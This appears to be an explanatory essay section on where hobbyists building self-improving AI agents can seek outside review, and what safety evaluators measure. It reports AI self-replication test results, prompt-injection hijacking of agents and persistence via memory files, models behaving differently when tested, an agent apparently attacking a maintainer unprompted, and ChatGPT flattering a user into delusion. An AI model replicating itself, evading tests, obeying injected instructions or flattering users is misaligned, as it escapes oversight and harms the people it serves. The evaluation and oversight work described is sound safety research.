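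By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that funds the research. It raised concerns about bias in 80% of the institute's projects and about deliberate misuse in 61%. In one case, researchers wanted to predict whether new chemicals were toxic. While working through the examples on the form, they realised that people could use the tool to design poisons. They asked government officials, companies and other scientists what to do, found the existing advice inadequate, and voluntarily went back to the ESR.

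Filling in the form helped that team a good deal even before any panellist had read it, and a hobbyist can answer the same questions alone. The second part, which asks what researchers would do about the dangers they name, is more useful than the first. The ESR added this requirement because researchers in early versions of the process tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely.

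Getting the panel itself to read a hobbyist's answers would be harder. The Stanford Daily reports that the ESR has received ad hoc requests to review projects outside the grant process, but that doesn't mean it accepts them from people with no link to Stanford. The ESR also has influence because researchers need its review to get funding, which wouldn't affect a hobbyist who pays for the work out of a salary. Bernstein and colleagues made the review a condition of funding because voluntary checklists and drop-in sessions reach only people who already care enough to use them.

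Academic conferences are more open, since anyone can submit a paper. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted several others conditionally. In 2023, the organisers of ICLR, another large conference, screened 190 papers flagged for ethical concerns. But the most a conference can do is refuse to publish a paper. Its reviewers take months and see the work when it is nearly finished, by which time the code may already be online.

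### Professional advice and published guidance

The ACM, the computing society that publishes the Code of Ethics, has a Committee on Professional Ethics that is responsible for interpreting the Code, teaching people to use it and judging complaints. According to the society's magazine, Communications of the ACM, the committee often receives questions about how to apply the Code. The ACM also lists an advice column, Ask an Ethicist, among its resources.

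A hobbyist can reasonably write to the committee to ask, for example, whether an agent should tell people it is an agent. Its members are experts in professional conduct and are unlikely to test whether a sandbox works. Their answer wouldn't bind a developer who isn't an ACM member, and ACM's complaints procedure doesn't cover non-members. Anyone who needs confidentiality should agree on it with the committee before describing the system, particularly since an advice column publishes its answers.

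The Partnership on AI is a non-profit organisation that brings companies, universities and campaign groups together to write guidance. Its 2021 recommendations on responsible publication encouraged researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, first released in 2023, is an online guide to releasing models. The developer picks a type of model and a type of release, and the website returns a list of recommended practices. The developer can do this in a few minutes without telling anyone about the system, but gets no outside review of it.

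The guide is for organisations that train models, so hobbyists fit its categories badly. Its "research release" category explicitly excludes small-scale individual projects, but its category for the most advanced models is broad. Developers are supposed to consider whether any of that category's signs apply, and one sign is that the provider lets the model carry out commands or act directly in the real world. Read literally, this would place a weekend project like the first version of OpenClaw among the most advanced systems.

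The Partnership surely had much larger models in mind, but its advice for that category suits an agent that acts in public. It recommends starting with restricted access and a staged release, and considering an open release only after the developer has shown that the safeguards are adequate.

An expanded version, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), fits hobbyists better because it divides responsibility among everyone who handles an open model. Someone who fine-tunes a published model is a "model adapter", and someone who builds a scaffold around one is closest to an "application developer". Both should add safeguards for their intended use, such as filters on the system's output. Adapters can also give outside researchers controlled access to look for ways the model could be misused.

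All of this is voluntary, and even companies follow such advice unevenly. AIhub (2026) describes a follow-up study of how model providers share information about their models' effects after release. Several leading organisations were working out what to share and how, but the rest were slow to start.

### Safety institutes, evaluators and security teams

The people who know most about testing dangerous AI systems work at government institutes and a few specialist organisations. The British institute AISI and its American counterpart CAISI both test advanced models, often with the developer's cooperation, but neither can forbid a release. It is unclear whether they would examine a hobbyist's agent on request, and governments' failure to answer MrLight's letters in 2020 is a reason for doubt. AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, for free, so a developer can run many of the same kinds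 of test without anyone's agreement.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission also runs a service desk that takes questions about the Act. This could help a hobbyist who can't tell whether fine-tuning a model makes her a provider. But she would learn only what the law requires, which may have little to do with whether the release is a good idea.

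METR and Apollo Research are independent evaluators. METR tests how much AI agents can do without help, and Apollo is best known for testing whether models deceive their users. Both have worked mainly with the large AI companies, so a hobbyist would be asking for an exception. Testing also uses a lot of resources. The Partnership on AI recommends giving outside evaluators of the most advanced models enough access, computing power and time, and adds that nobody yet knows how to make such audits robust. A hobbyist who has built a new scaffold around a rented model can easily offer access to it, but may not be able to pay for the computing power.

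Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) are much easier to approach. They help people report security flaws to whoever can fix them, and they are used to hearing from strangers. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, normally keeps a report private for up to 45 days after first trying to contact the software's maker, and then publishes it. A developer whose agent finds a flaw in someone else's program should tell such a team if the maker doesn't respond. But CERTs deal with flaws, so a developer would have nothing to report to them about an agent that works as intended, even if its purpose is to publish angry blog posts about volunteers.

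A developer can also write to individual researchers, who can be the quickest to respond and can give an opinion on whatever the developer asks. Connor Leahy, for example, got useful answers about his copy of GPT-2 within a week. But researchers have no duty to answer or to keep the conversation private, and the developer has to judge whether they are competent, which is hard for a beginner. Posting on a forum reaches everyone, including people who might want to copy the system.

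### GPT-4chan and the platform that hosted it

A hobbyist is most likely to encounter an outside reviewer on the website that hosts the code or weights. These sites accept uploads from almost anyone and mostly review them after publication, when somebody complains. For example, the deepfake project that Widder and colleagues studied was already in use when GitHub put it behind a login page.

The Partnership on AI suggests that hosts could check the documentation of some models before accepting them. It also sees problems with this, because software changes constantly and a host that approves each upload looks more like a publisher than a neutral platform.

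In 2022, Hugging Face had to decide what to do about a model made by one person, Yannic Kilcher, who explains AI research on YouTube. Kilcher took GPT-J, an open model from Leahy's group EleutherAI, and trained it further on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where users commonly post racist and antisemitic abuse. He then let bots running the new model, GPT-4chan, pose as people on the same board, where they wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days. On 3 June he released a video about the experiment and put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

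People began arguing about it on the model's page. In *Decision to Post*, KCramer could understand training and testing such a model, but not letting it write 30,000 unfiltered posts. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, added that no ethics board would have let the developer expose teenagers to generated abuse without their knowledge. She wanted people to register and describe their research before they could download the model, as they must for many medical datasets.

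Kilcher defended himself by asking Oakden-Rayner for a concrete harm that people could do with his model but not with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. This argument is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing tools. He also pointed out that he hadn't published the code for the bots, and that most websites would block them anyway. He told The Verge that the experiment was a prank, and that users of the board expected bots and foul language. Fortune (2022) reports that he had warned people the model was "quite vile", and that he thought the experiment had started a useful discussion about bots.

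He also said that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3, because it did slightly better on a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Andrey Kurenkov, who reviewed the affair for The Gradient, was unconvinced. On the test's multiple-choice version, all these models do worse than random guessing, so a model can improve its score by becoming more random.

The argument about marginal risk is the best part of Kilcher's defence. GPT-J and the posts he trained it on were already public, so a determined programmer could have made the same model. But he saved less determined people the work, and it was too early to ask for a documented victim within days of the release. The argument also covers only publishing the model, so it doesn't excuse Kilcher for flooding a message board with abuse, even if other people could have done the same.

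Delangue, Hugging Face's chief, called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". After a long internal debate, the company at first kept the model available because researchers might learn from it, but disabled the box that let visitors try it on the page. One commenter replied that the greater danger was somebody downloading the model and generating thousands of posts. The company then quickly added a feature to restrict who could download it, and soon disabled access completely. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and one of them had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

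Delangue said that Hugging Face would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of the experiment if he had asked about it. Kilcher did contact the company before releasing the model, according to Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, but the feature for restricting downloads wasn't ready. In hindsight, Tunstall thought the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait. So Kilcher deserves some credit for consulting Hugging Face about the release, and the company missed its best chance to limit the damage. He seems to have been less careful about the bots. The project took about three months, and Kurenkov found no written discussion of possible harms in the project's public chat, although people may have discussed them by voice.

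Later that June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a letter condemning Kilcher's actions, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. Liang and Reich (2022) accepted that somebody might have a good reason to train a model on toxic text, but they objected to Kilcher using his model to post hateful comments without disclosing that a bot wrote them. Kurenkov signed the letter, so his account of the affair isn't neutral.

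Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* called the letter "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" against a single independent researcher. The complaint is partly justified, since many of the signatories held senior jobs at famous universities and companies, and Kilcher could no longer take back the posts. But public criticism was a fair response because he had a large audience and had chosen to make the experiment public. The letter's main weakness was that it came after the experiment. Liang and Reich noted that the field lacked shared norms for releasing models, and the signatories named one thing that hobbyists shouldn't do, but they didn't offer to review anybody's project beforehand.

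Giving advice in public can also expose people to harassment. After her exchange with Kilcher, Oakden-Rayner received many transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. Specialists who saw this may prefer not to comment on another hobbyist's model.

### Amateur biologists and their experts

Amateur biologists faced a similar problem ten years earlier and tried to solve it before anything went badly wrong. DIYbio, a network of people who do biology in garages and shared laboratories, held congresses in London and San Francisco in 2011 to draft its first codes of ethics, according to *About DIYbio.org*. The codes were short lists of principles, such as working safely, being open about one's work and using biology only for peaceful purposes. The European code also included being modest about how much one knows. Nobody could enforce the codes, but they were probably easier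 to accept because the amateurs had written them themselves.

A code can't cover how to handle every culture in every kitchen, so in January 2013 DIYbio opened a free service called Ask a Biosafety Expert, with a grant from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. According to *How It Works*, anyone could submit a question online without giving contact details, and a few volunteer experts would draft an answer to publish on the website. The volunteers didn't promise to answer every question, and the site's *disclaimer* described their answers as educational and no substitute for a person's own judgement.

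The questions were practical. The Lab World Group's *Biohacker Hotline, Does it Really Exist?* mentions people who wanted to know how to assemble a spill kit and whether to worry about faecal samples growing in a bedroom. The volunteers were well qualified to answer. *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, a history of the service, lists several who managed biosafety at universities professionally.

It is less clear how many people used it. At the launch, Bobe (2013) wrote in *Ask a Biosafety Expert* that he had three experts and didn't know how many questions to expect. A year later, a member of the mailing list asked whether more answers were coming, since the last one was a couple of months old. In the thread *Ask a Biosafety Expert* (2014), Bobe replied that the service now had 14 volunteers and had answered six questions over the past few weeks. That output is respectable for unpaid work but small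 for a network with thousands of members.

*Ask a Biosafety Expert* ran for several years before closing. In the closure notice, Bobe calls it an experiment and says the experts often knew too little about a person's workspace, which mattered a great deal to the answer. He invites foundations interested in funding something similar to contact him, and suggests that anyone with a question look for a sympathetic professional at a local university.

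The Scientist reports that Genspace, a shared laboratory in New York, recruited an outside board in 2011 to answer safety questions and review whether certain projects were appropriate for the laboratory. Its advisers could learn much more about the work than advisers who answer questions on a website. A shared laboratory can also turn a project away, whereas someone who asks a question on a website can ignore the reply.

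Programmers could copy much of this. Published answers would be especially useful, because many hobbyists building agents face the same questions, such as whether an agent should be able to post without approval. An expert would also have more context than one advising a biologist who works in a kitchen, because a developer can send the entire program and its logs. The expert still wouldn't know who will run the program after an open release, or with which model.

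Other parts would be harder to copy. The biosafety volunteers could rely on laboratory rules their profession had developed over decades, but experts on AI agents have far fewer established practices. They would also need more time, because reading a program that rewrites itself takes longer than explaining how to clean up a spill. Even the biologists' service depended on grants and on people giving up their evenings.

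Some amateurs were also afraid to ask. In *Free biosafety advice kits for community labs* (2014), Marc Juul, a member of the mailing list, welcomed the service but worried that it could lead to "a visit from the authorities", because leaving out contact details doesn't make a question anonymous. A programmer who suspects that an agent has already broken into something has the same reason to hesitate, and a stronger one if the body they would consult is a regulator.

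## What do outside bodies monitor about self-improving agents?

Hobbyists who can't get an outside body to examine their agent can still read what these bodies publish about other systems. Most of these bodies test language models, because the model determines much of what an agent can do. Few of their results concern agents that rewrite themselves, so developers have to work out what the other results imply for such agents.

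### Can an agent copy itself?

An agent that could copy itself to new computers and keep running there would be hard to shut down. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers tests of the skills this would take. The tests come from RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks that include passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company.

AISI tracks 11 of the tasks over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on them less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

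UK AISI thinks these models would still be unlikely to replicate in the real world, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anybody noticing. The models were best at the early steps, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto a new machine and stay there. A model with an independent 60% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. The tests are also simpler than real conditions, because AISI simulates outside services such as payment companies where it can.

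A failure on these tests is more informative than a success. UK AISI argues that a model probably can't replicate by itself if it can't do the component tasks, but doesn't claim that a model that can do them all could replicate. UK AISI has also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate without being told to.

These results cover models released up to October 2025. Developers can now rent much more capable ones, so 60% is probably too low for the best current models.

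### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. It pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and has each AI agent try every task six times. It then fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve can be written as

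chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. With a horizon of two hours and *β* = 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of attempts at half-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than a person at the tasks they can complete.

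Time horizons have grown from about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). To find the limit of what a model can do, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it has few that are hard enough. In its January 2026 collection, 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

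The human times are uncertain too. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might reduce the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. A January note by METR (2026) reports similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR's chart is therefore more useful to a developer whose agent rewrites code than to one whose agent clicks through websites.

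METR tests more directly whether AI can improve AI, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimates that each further 1% cut costs about $2,500 in human work, most of it spent on ideas that fail.

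METR gave six models the record-holding training code from March 2026 and up to $10,000 per run to improve it. It then estimated each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

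These are small gains, but volunteers had already made 78 improvements to the code, so few easy ones were left. The Decoder notes that newer models could change the results. The figure for the cost of the human work comes from interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates, and METR calls it very uncertain. Still, the contest tests almost exactly what Karpathy's autoresearch does at home, and it measures cost as well as results.

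### Agents, risk lists and incident records

The American institute CAISI has mostly examined whether outsiders can take control of an agent through prompt injection. In January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated office tasks. The collection's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the testers' strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. In September 2025, CAISI found that agents using a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models. It launched an initiative on standards for agents in February 2026.

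None of this measures self-improvement, but hijacking is worse in an agent that edits its own instructions. If such an agent saves a planted instruction to its memory file, it will follow that instruction again the next day, whereas an ordinary agent may lose it when the session ends.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk. It names four risks they must always assess:

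- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The Code also lists abilities that could contribute to such risks, including self-replication, self-improvement and automating AI research. The companies measure their own models and send reports to the EU AI Office, so the Code has produced no public score for self-improvement.

More than 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. They reviewed existing evidence but ran no tests themselves. They concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas. They also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

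The AI Agent Index covers finished products rather than models. For the 2025 edition, published in February 2026, Leon Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers disclosed about 30 prominent agents. For 25 agents, the developers had published no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 they had published nothing about testing by outsiders. Some developers may have run tests and kept the results private, so the Index is better evidence of how open developers are than of how safe their agents are.

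Incident databases record harm after it happens. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide what to list. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news articles. Both depend heavily on press coverage. Scott Shambaugh's case is easy to find because he wrote about it and journalists then covered it. A maintainer who quietly blocks an abusive agent may leave no record, so these databases can't show how often agents cause trouble.

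### When does self-improvement sustain itself?

An agent can improve itself for months without its rate of improvement increasing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what it would take for the process to speed up by itself. The paper defines this "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI systems continuing to accelerate progress even if nobody adds researchers or computing power. A company whose models improve faster because it keeps buying more chips doesn't meet the definition.

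The basic model tracks algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Raising *A* affects the pace of further improvement in two ways. First, researchers use up some of the easy ideas, although they can build on what they found. Second, more efficient methods produce more capable models, which help find the next improvement.

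An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Let *d* be the direct effect of efficiency on the pace of improvement, *a* the effect of efficiency on the models' abilities, and *c* the effect of those abilities on the pace of improvement. Acceleration sustains itself if

*d* + *a* × *c* > 1.

Suppose *d* = 0.4, *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8, which gives a total of 0.8. When efficiency doubles, the amount of improvement per year rises by 74%, which is less than double, so the percentage growth rate falls by 13% even though the AI is helping. If *c* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1, and each doubling of efficiency increases the growth rate by 7%. Because the model multiplies *a* by *c*, a low value of either is enough to stop the loop from sustaining itself. Very capable models won't sustain it if every idea still has to wait months for an experiment.

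Nobody knows these elasticities well, so Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They calculate that to meet it, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the real figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, research would become 2.4 times as productive at 9% per point, and four times as productive at 15%.

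In September 2026 they judged that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but they found ample evidence that the loops were strengthening and didn't rule it out in the near future. The estimate is rough because it relies partly on people's impressions of their own productivity. A better one would require companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

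Acceleration can also start and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing for that process to zero, the total only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

A hobbyist's self-improving agent may well improve in a temporary burst, because it usually rewrites its scaffold while the model's weights stay the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rising scores showed improvement, but not self-sustaining acceleration, which is a much stronger result. To show acceleration, later versions would have to find proportionally larger improvements than earlier ones with the same model and budget. Test scores are a poor measure of acceleration because they can't exceed 100%, so gains must eventually shrink. Training speed, which the NanoGPT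 contest measures, has much more room to improve.

### What the laboratories measure themselves

The companies that build the largest models have the best data on self-improvement and decide how much of it to publish. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that the figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

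Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of its AI research its Claude models lead. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, in early 2026 Claude did almost none of this work from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter of it that way, with people still supervising. Anthropic says it used its models to make the ratings. A model may misjudge who led a piece of work, and outsiders can't check the ratings without seeing the work.

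In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were too coarse to reveal much about risk.

Anthropic then gave METR much more access. For 11 weeks, METR's researchers studied internal test scores, training data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. thezvi quotes their main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on the company's version of the Epoch index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thought progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not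 the cause, and attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model gave a far higher figure, estimating that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Both figures could be right if the staff are describing the parts of their job that AI does best. But METR's complaint about the earlier survey also applies to these estimates, and the test scores are better evidence.

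The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publishing the details would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. METR doesn't accept payment for such assessments, though it depends on the companies for access.

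Rodriguez describes the philosopher Toby Ord's alternative reading of the public scores. Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. With that jump accounted for, progress looks only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. He may well be right, but outsiders can't confirm it.

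Naam argues more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on the chart predicted. METR's finding about Anthropic concerns a different company and easily graded tasks, so these data don't contradict it, but they are a good reason not to assume that messy work is speeding up just as much.

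Anthropic had set itself a warning threshold, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, just under two. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since declared, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it has crossed the threshold.

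Crossing this threshold is different from passing Cunningham and colleagues' test, because research can double in speed with AI's help and then stay at that speed. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration within a year, though it wasn't confident because its view had changed several times as more information arrived. The redacted data would be very useful for improving the 9% estimate.

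### What the monitoring misses

The programmes choose what to examine in ways that mostly leave out a hobbyist's work.

| Programme | What it covers | Would it cover one person's scaffold? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's model tests | The most capable models, and some open ones | Only as a way to test a model |
| METR's time horizons | Notable public models, as staff time allows | Only as a way to test a model |
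| METR's risk assessments | Companies that grant access | No |
| CAISI's tests | Leading American models and prominent foreign ones | Unlikely |
| EU Code of Practice | Models with systemic risk | No |
| AI Agent Index | Prominent agents | Only if it became prominent |
| Incident databases | Reported harm | Yes, afterwards |

The main programmes follow large developers and computing power, and none of them sets out to track scaffolds that individuals publish. METR (2025), for example, proposed regular assessments of the risk of losing control of AI, which would go company by company and combine the results into an industry-wide assessment. Some smaller project may track individuals' scaffolds, and security companies examined OpenClaw closely once it was famous.

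Testing models covers many agents at once, because a few companies produce the most capable models and every scaffold depends on a model. A single METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so nobody could test every scaffold on GitHub this way. METR can't keep up even with the models. It warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record, and in early September 2026 it still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

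A new scaffold can change what an already tested model can do. UK AISI compared the best models in a very simple scaffold with the best agents that outsiders had built around them. In late 2024, the outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40%. Historically, even the newest model in the simple scaffold didn't match the best agent of the previous generation, so a good scaffold improved results more than a new model did. The gap had narrowed by late 2025. AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had come to matter less, whether the test had become too easy to show a difference, or whether builders needed time to catch up with the new models.

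The Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved scaffold had an even larger effect, roughly tripling Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score. Anyone who tested the model only in the original scaffold would have badly underestimated it.

METR tries several scaffolds on a small set of tasks before it runs the full test, and the EU's Code calls for companies to test their models with tools and scaffolds like those people will use. But these tests can only use scaffolds that exist at the time. If a hobbyist publishes a much better scaffold in March, a test from January no longer shows what the model can do, and no programme is required to repeat it.

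Another problem is that the tested version of a self-improving agent is soon out of date. An operator may run it for another fifty rounds, with a different goal and a newer model, and never publish the result. A company that rents out the model sees the agent's requests but not everything the agent does with the answers, and if the model runs at home, only the operator can see what the agent does.

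### Tests a developer can run at home

A developer can fill part of this gap with Inspect, AISI's free testing software, which runs many public tests. AISI built RepliBench with it. AISI doesn't publish the details of its high-risk tasks, so a hobbyist can't repeat all of its work. METR publishes its analysis code and raw results but also withholds some tasks, partly to keep them out of models' training data.

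Four public tests cover different aspects of an agent's behaviour. AgentHarm, which AISI helped to write, tests whether an agent refuses each of 110 harmful requests.

| Test | What it measures | What a good result would not prove |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real projects | That the agent can fix bugs it hasn't met in training |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Speeding up a model's training | That improvement will continue or accelerate |
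| AgentDojo | Resisting hidden instructions | That it would resist a new attack |
| AgentHarm | Refusing harmful requests | That it won't do harm nobody asked for |

Speedrun contestants train the model on eight high-end GPUs, which rent for about $2 an hour each, so a two-minute attempt costs only about 50 cents. The model fees for an agent that tries hundreds of ideas would usually be much higher.

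An agent could pass AgentHarm and still behave like the one that attacked Shambaugh. If that agent's operator was telling the truth, nobody asked for the attack, so there was no harmful request to refuse. A developer who wants to test for this has to write new scenarios, such as one where a simulated maintainer rejects the agent's code, and see what the agent does next.

The number of runs matters too. Suppose an agent behaves badly with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others. The chance that it behaves well *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest *p* that the clean runs haven't ruled out with 95% confidence, which is roughly

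*p* = 3/*n*.

After 100 clean runs, the agent might still misbehave 3% of the time. Ruling out a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 clean runs, or $3,000 at ten cents each. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the test. Models also sometimes recognise a test and act differently. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts and found a few cases of this, but no model reasoning about deliberately doing badly.

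The developer of a self-improving agent should test the latest version as well as the first, using the model that operators are likely to connect. The developer must also keep the safety test out of the loop that selects new versions. Otherwise the loop will favour versions that happen to do well on that test, and their scores will overstate how safely they behave. Similarly, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent did better on the tasks that had guided its evolution than on the full set.

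## What speaks against consulting, and how much should be disclosed?

A developer may have sensible reasons for releasing an agent without consulting anyone. Outsiders can be ignorant, slow or self-interested, and some repeat what they are told. But most of these are better reasons to choose advisers carefully and limit what they learn than to consult nobody.

### Objections to asking

An ethics committee may consist of a lawyer, a philosopher and a doctor, none of whom can read a program that rewrites itself. They might approve a dangerous agent because its developer described it reassuringly, or object to a harmless one because "self-improving" sounds alarming. A developer who trusts such an answer is worse off than one who never asked. But this is only a reason not to ask the committee technical questions. A security engineer can judge whether a sandbox works, and a volunteer maintainer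 knows better than any engineer whether volunteers want to hear from the agent.

Reviewers can also expect blame if they approve an agent that later harasses somebody, but if they block one that would have saved thousands of people an hour a week, those people will never complain. Even honest reviewers will therefore tend to refuse too often, though Stanford's panel eventually supported all 41 proposals in its first year. Developers have the opposite bias, because they get the attention from a release while strangers suffer much of the harm. It helps to ask reviewers for reasons instead of a verdict, because anyone can check a specific claim such as "your agent writes its password to the log".

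A company that sells agents gains when hobbyists hold back free ones, and its staff may sincerely believe that only companies with big safety teams should release them. If every hobbyist consulted the same three or four companies, those companies could end up choosing their own competition. That is a good argument against giving them a veto, but a weaker one against listening to them, because an interested party can still be right about facts. OpenAI had an interest in Connor Leahy holding back his copy of GPT-2, but the test scores it helped him produce were correct.

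Review also delays useful work. Suppose a release would do *v* units of good a week and a review takes *w* weeks. If the review has a probability *r* of finding a fault that would have done *H* units of harm, waiting is worthwhile when

*r* × *H* > *v* × *w*.

With invented values of *v* = 2, *w* = 3, *r* = 0.05 and *H* = 400, waiting loses 6 units and saves 20. For an agent that sorts recipes, *H* might be 20, and the review would save only 1. So the objection holds for small projects and for slow reviews. A developer can address slow reviews by giving advisers a deadline.

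Some developers seek advice mainly so that they can say they did. They consult five people and quote only the one who approved, or describe the agent too vaguely for anyone to object. Even sincere developers may become less careful once an expert has approved, while the expert assumes that they have checked everything else. The developer still makes the decision and is responsible for it, though an adviser who answers carelessly deserves some blame too. One safeguard is to write down beforehand which answers would stop the release, because a developer who can't think of any isn't really consulting.

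Finally, a developer who asks for advice may get no reply, as MrLight discovered after writing to governments. It would be equally wrong to treat silence as permission, since the recipients may not have read the email, or as proof that the experts are blind, since they may be getting too many messages from people who are wrong.

### Breakthroughs that did not exist

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, talked to it for 300 hours over the next 21 days, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that when he objected that he hadn't graduated from high school, the chatbot replied that this gave him a unique perspective. He came to believe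 that his new mathematics could break encryption, and contacted authorities in the United States and Canada to warn them. When nobody responded, he began to doubt it. He gave up the idea after Google's chatbot, Gemini, told him it was impossible.

Brooks thought he had found something dangerous and tried to tell the authorities, as a responsible discoverer should, but there was no danger. Anyone who urges developers to consult outside bodies has to expect many messages like his.

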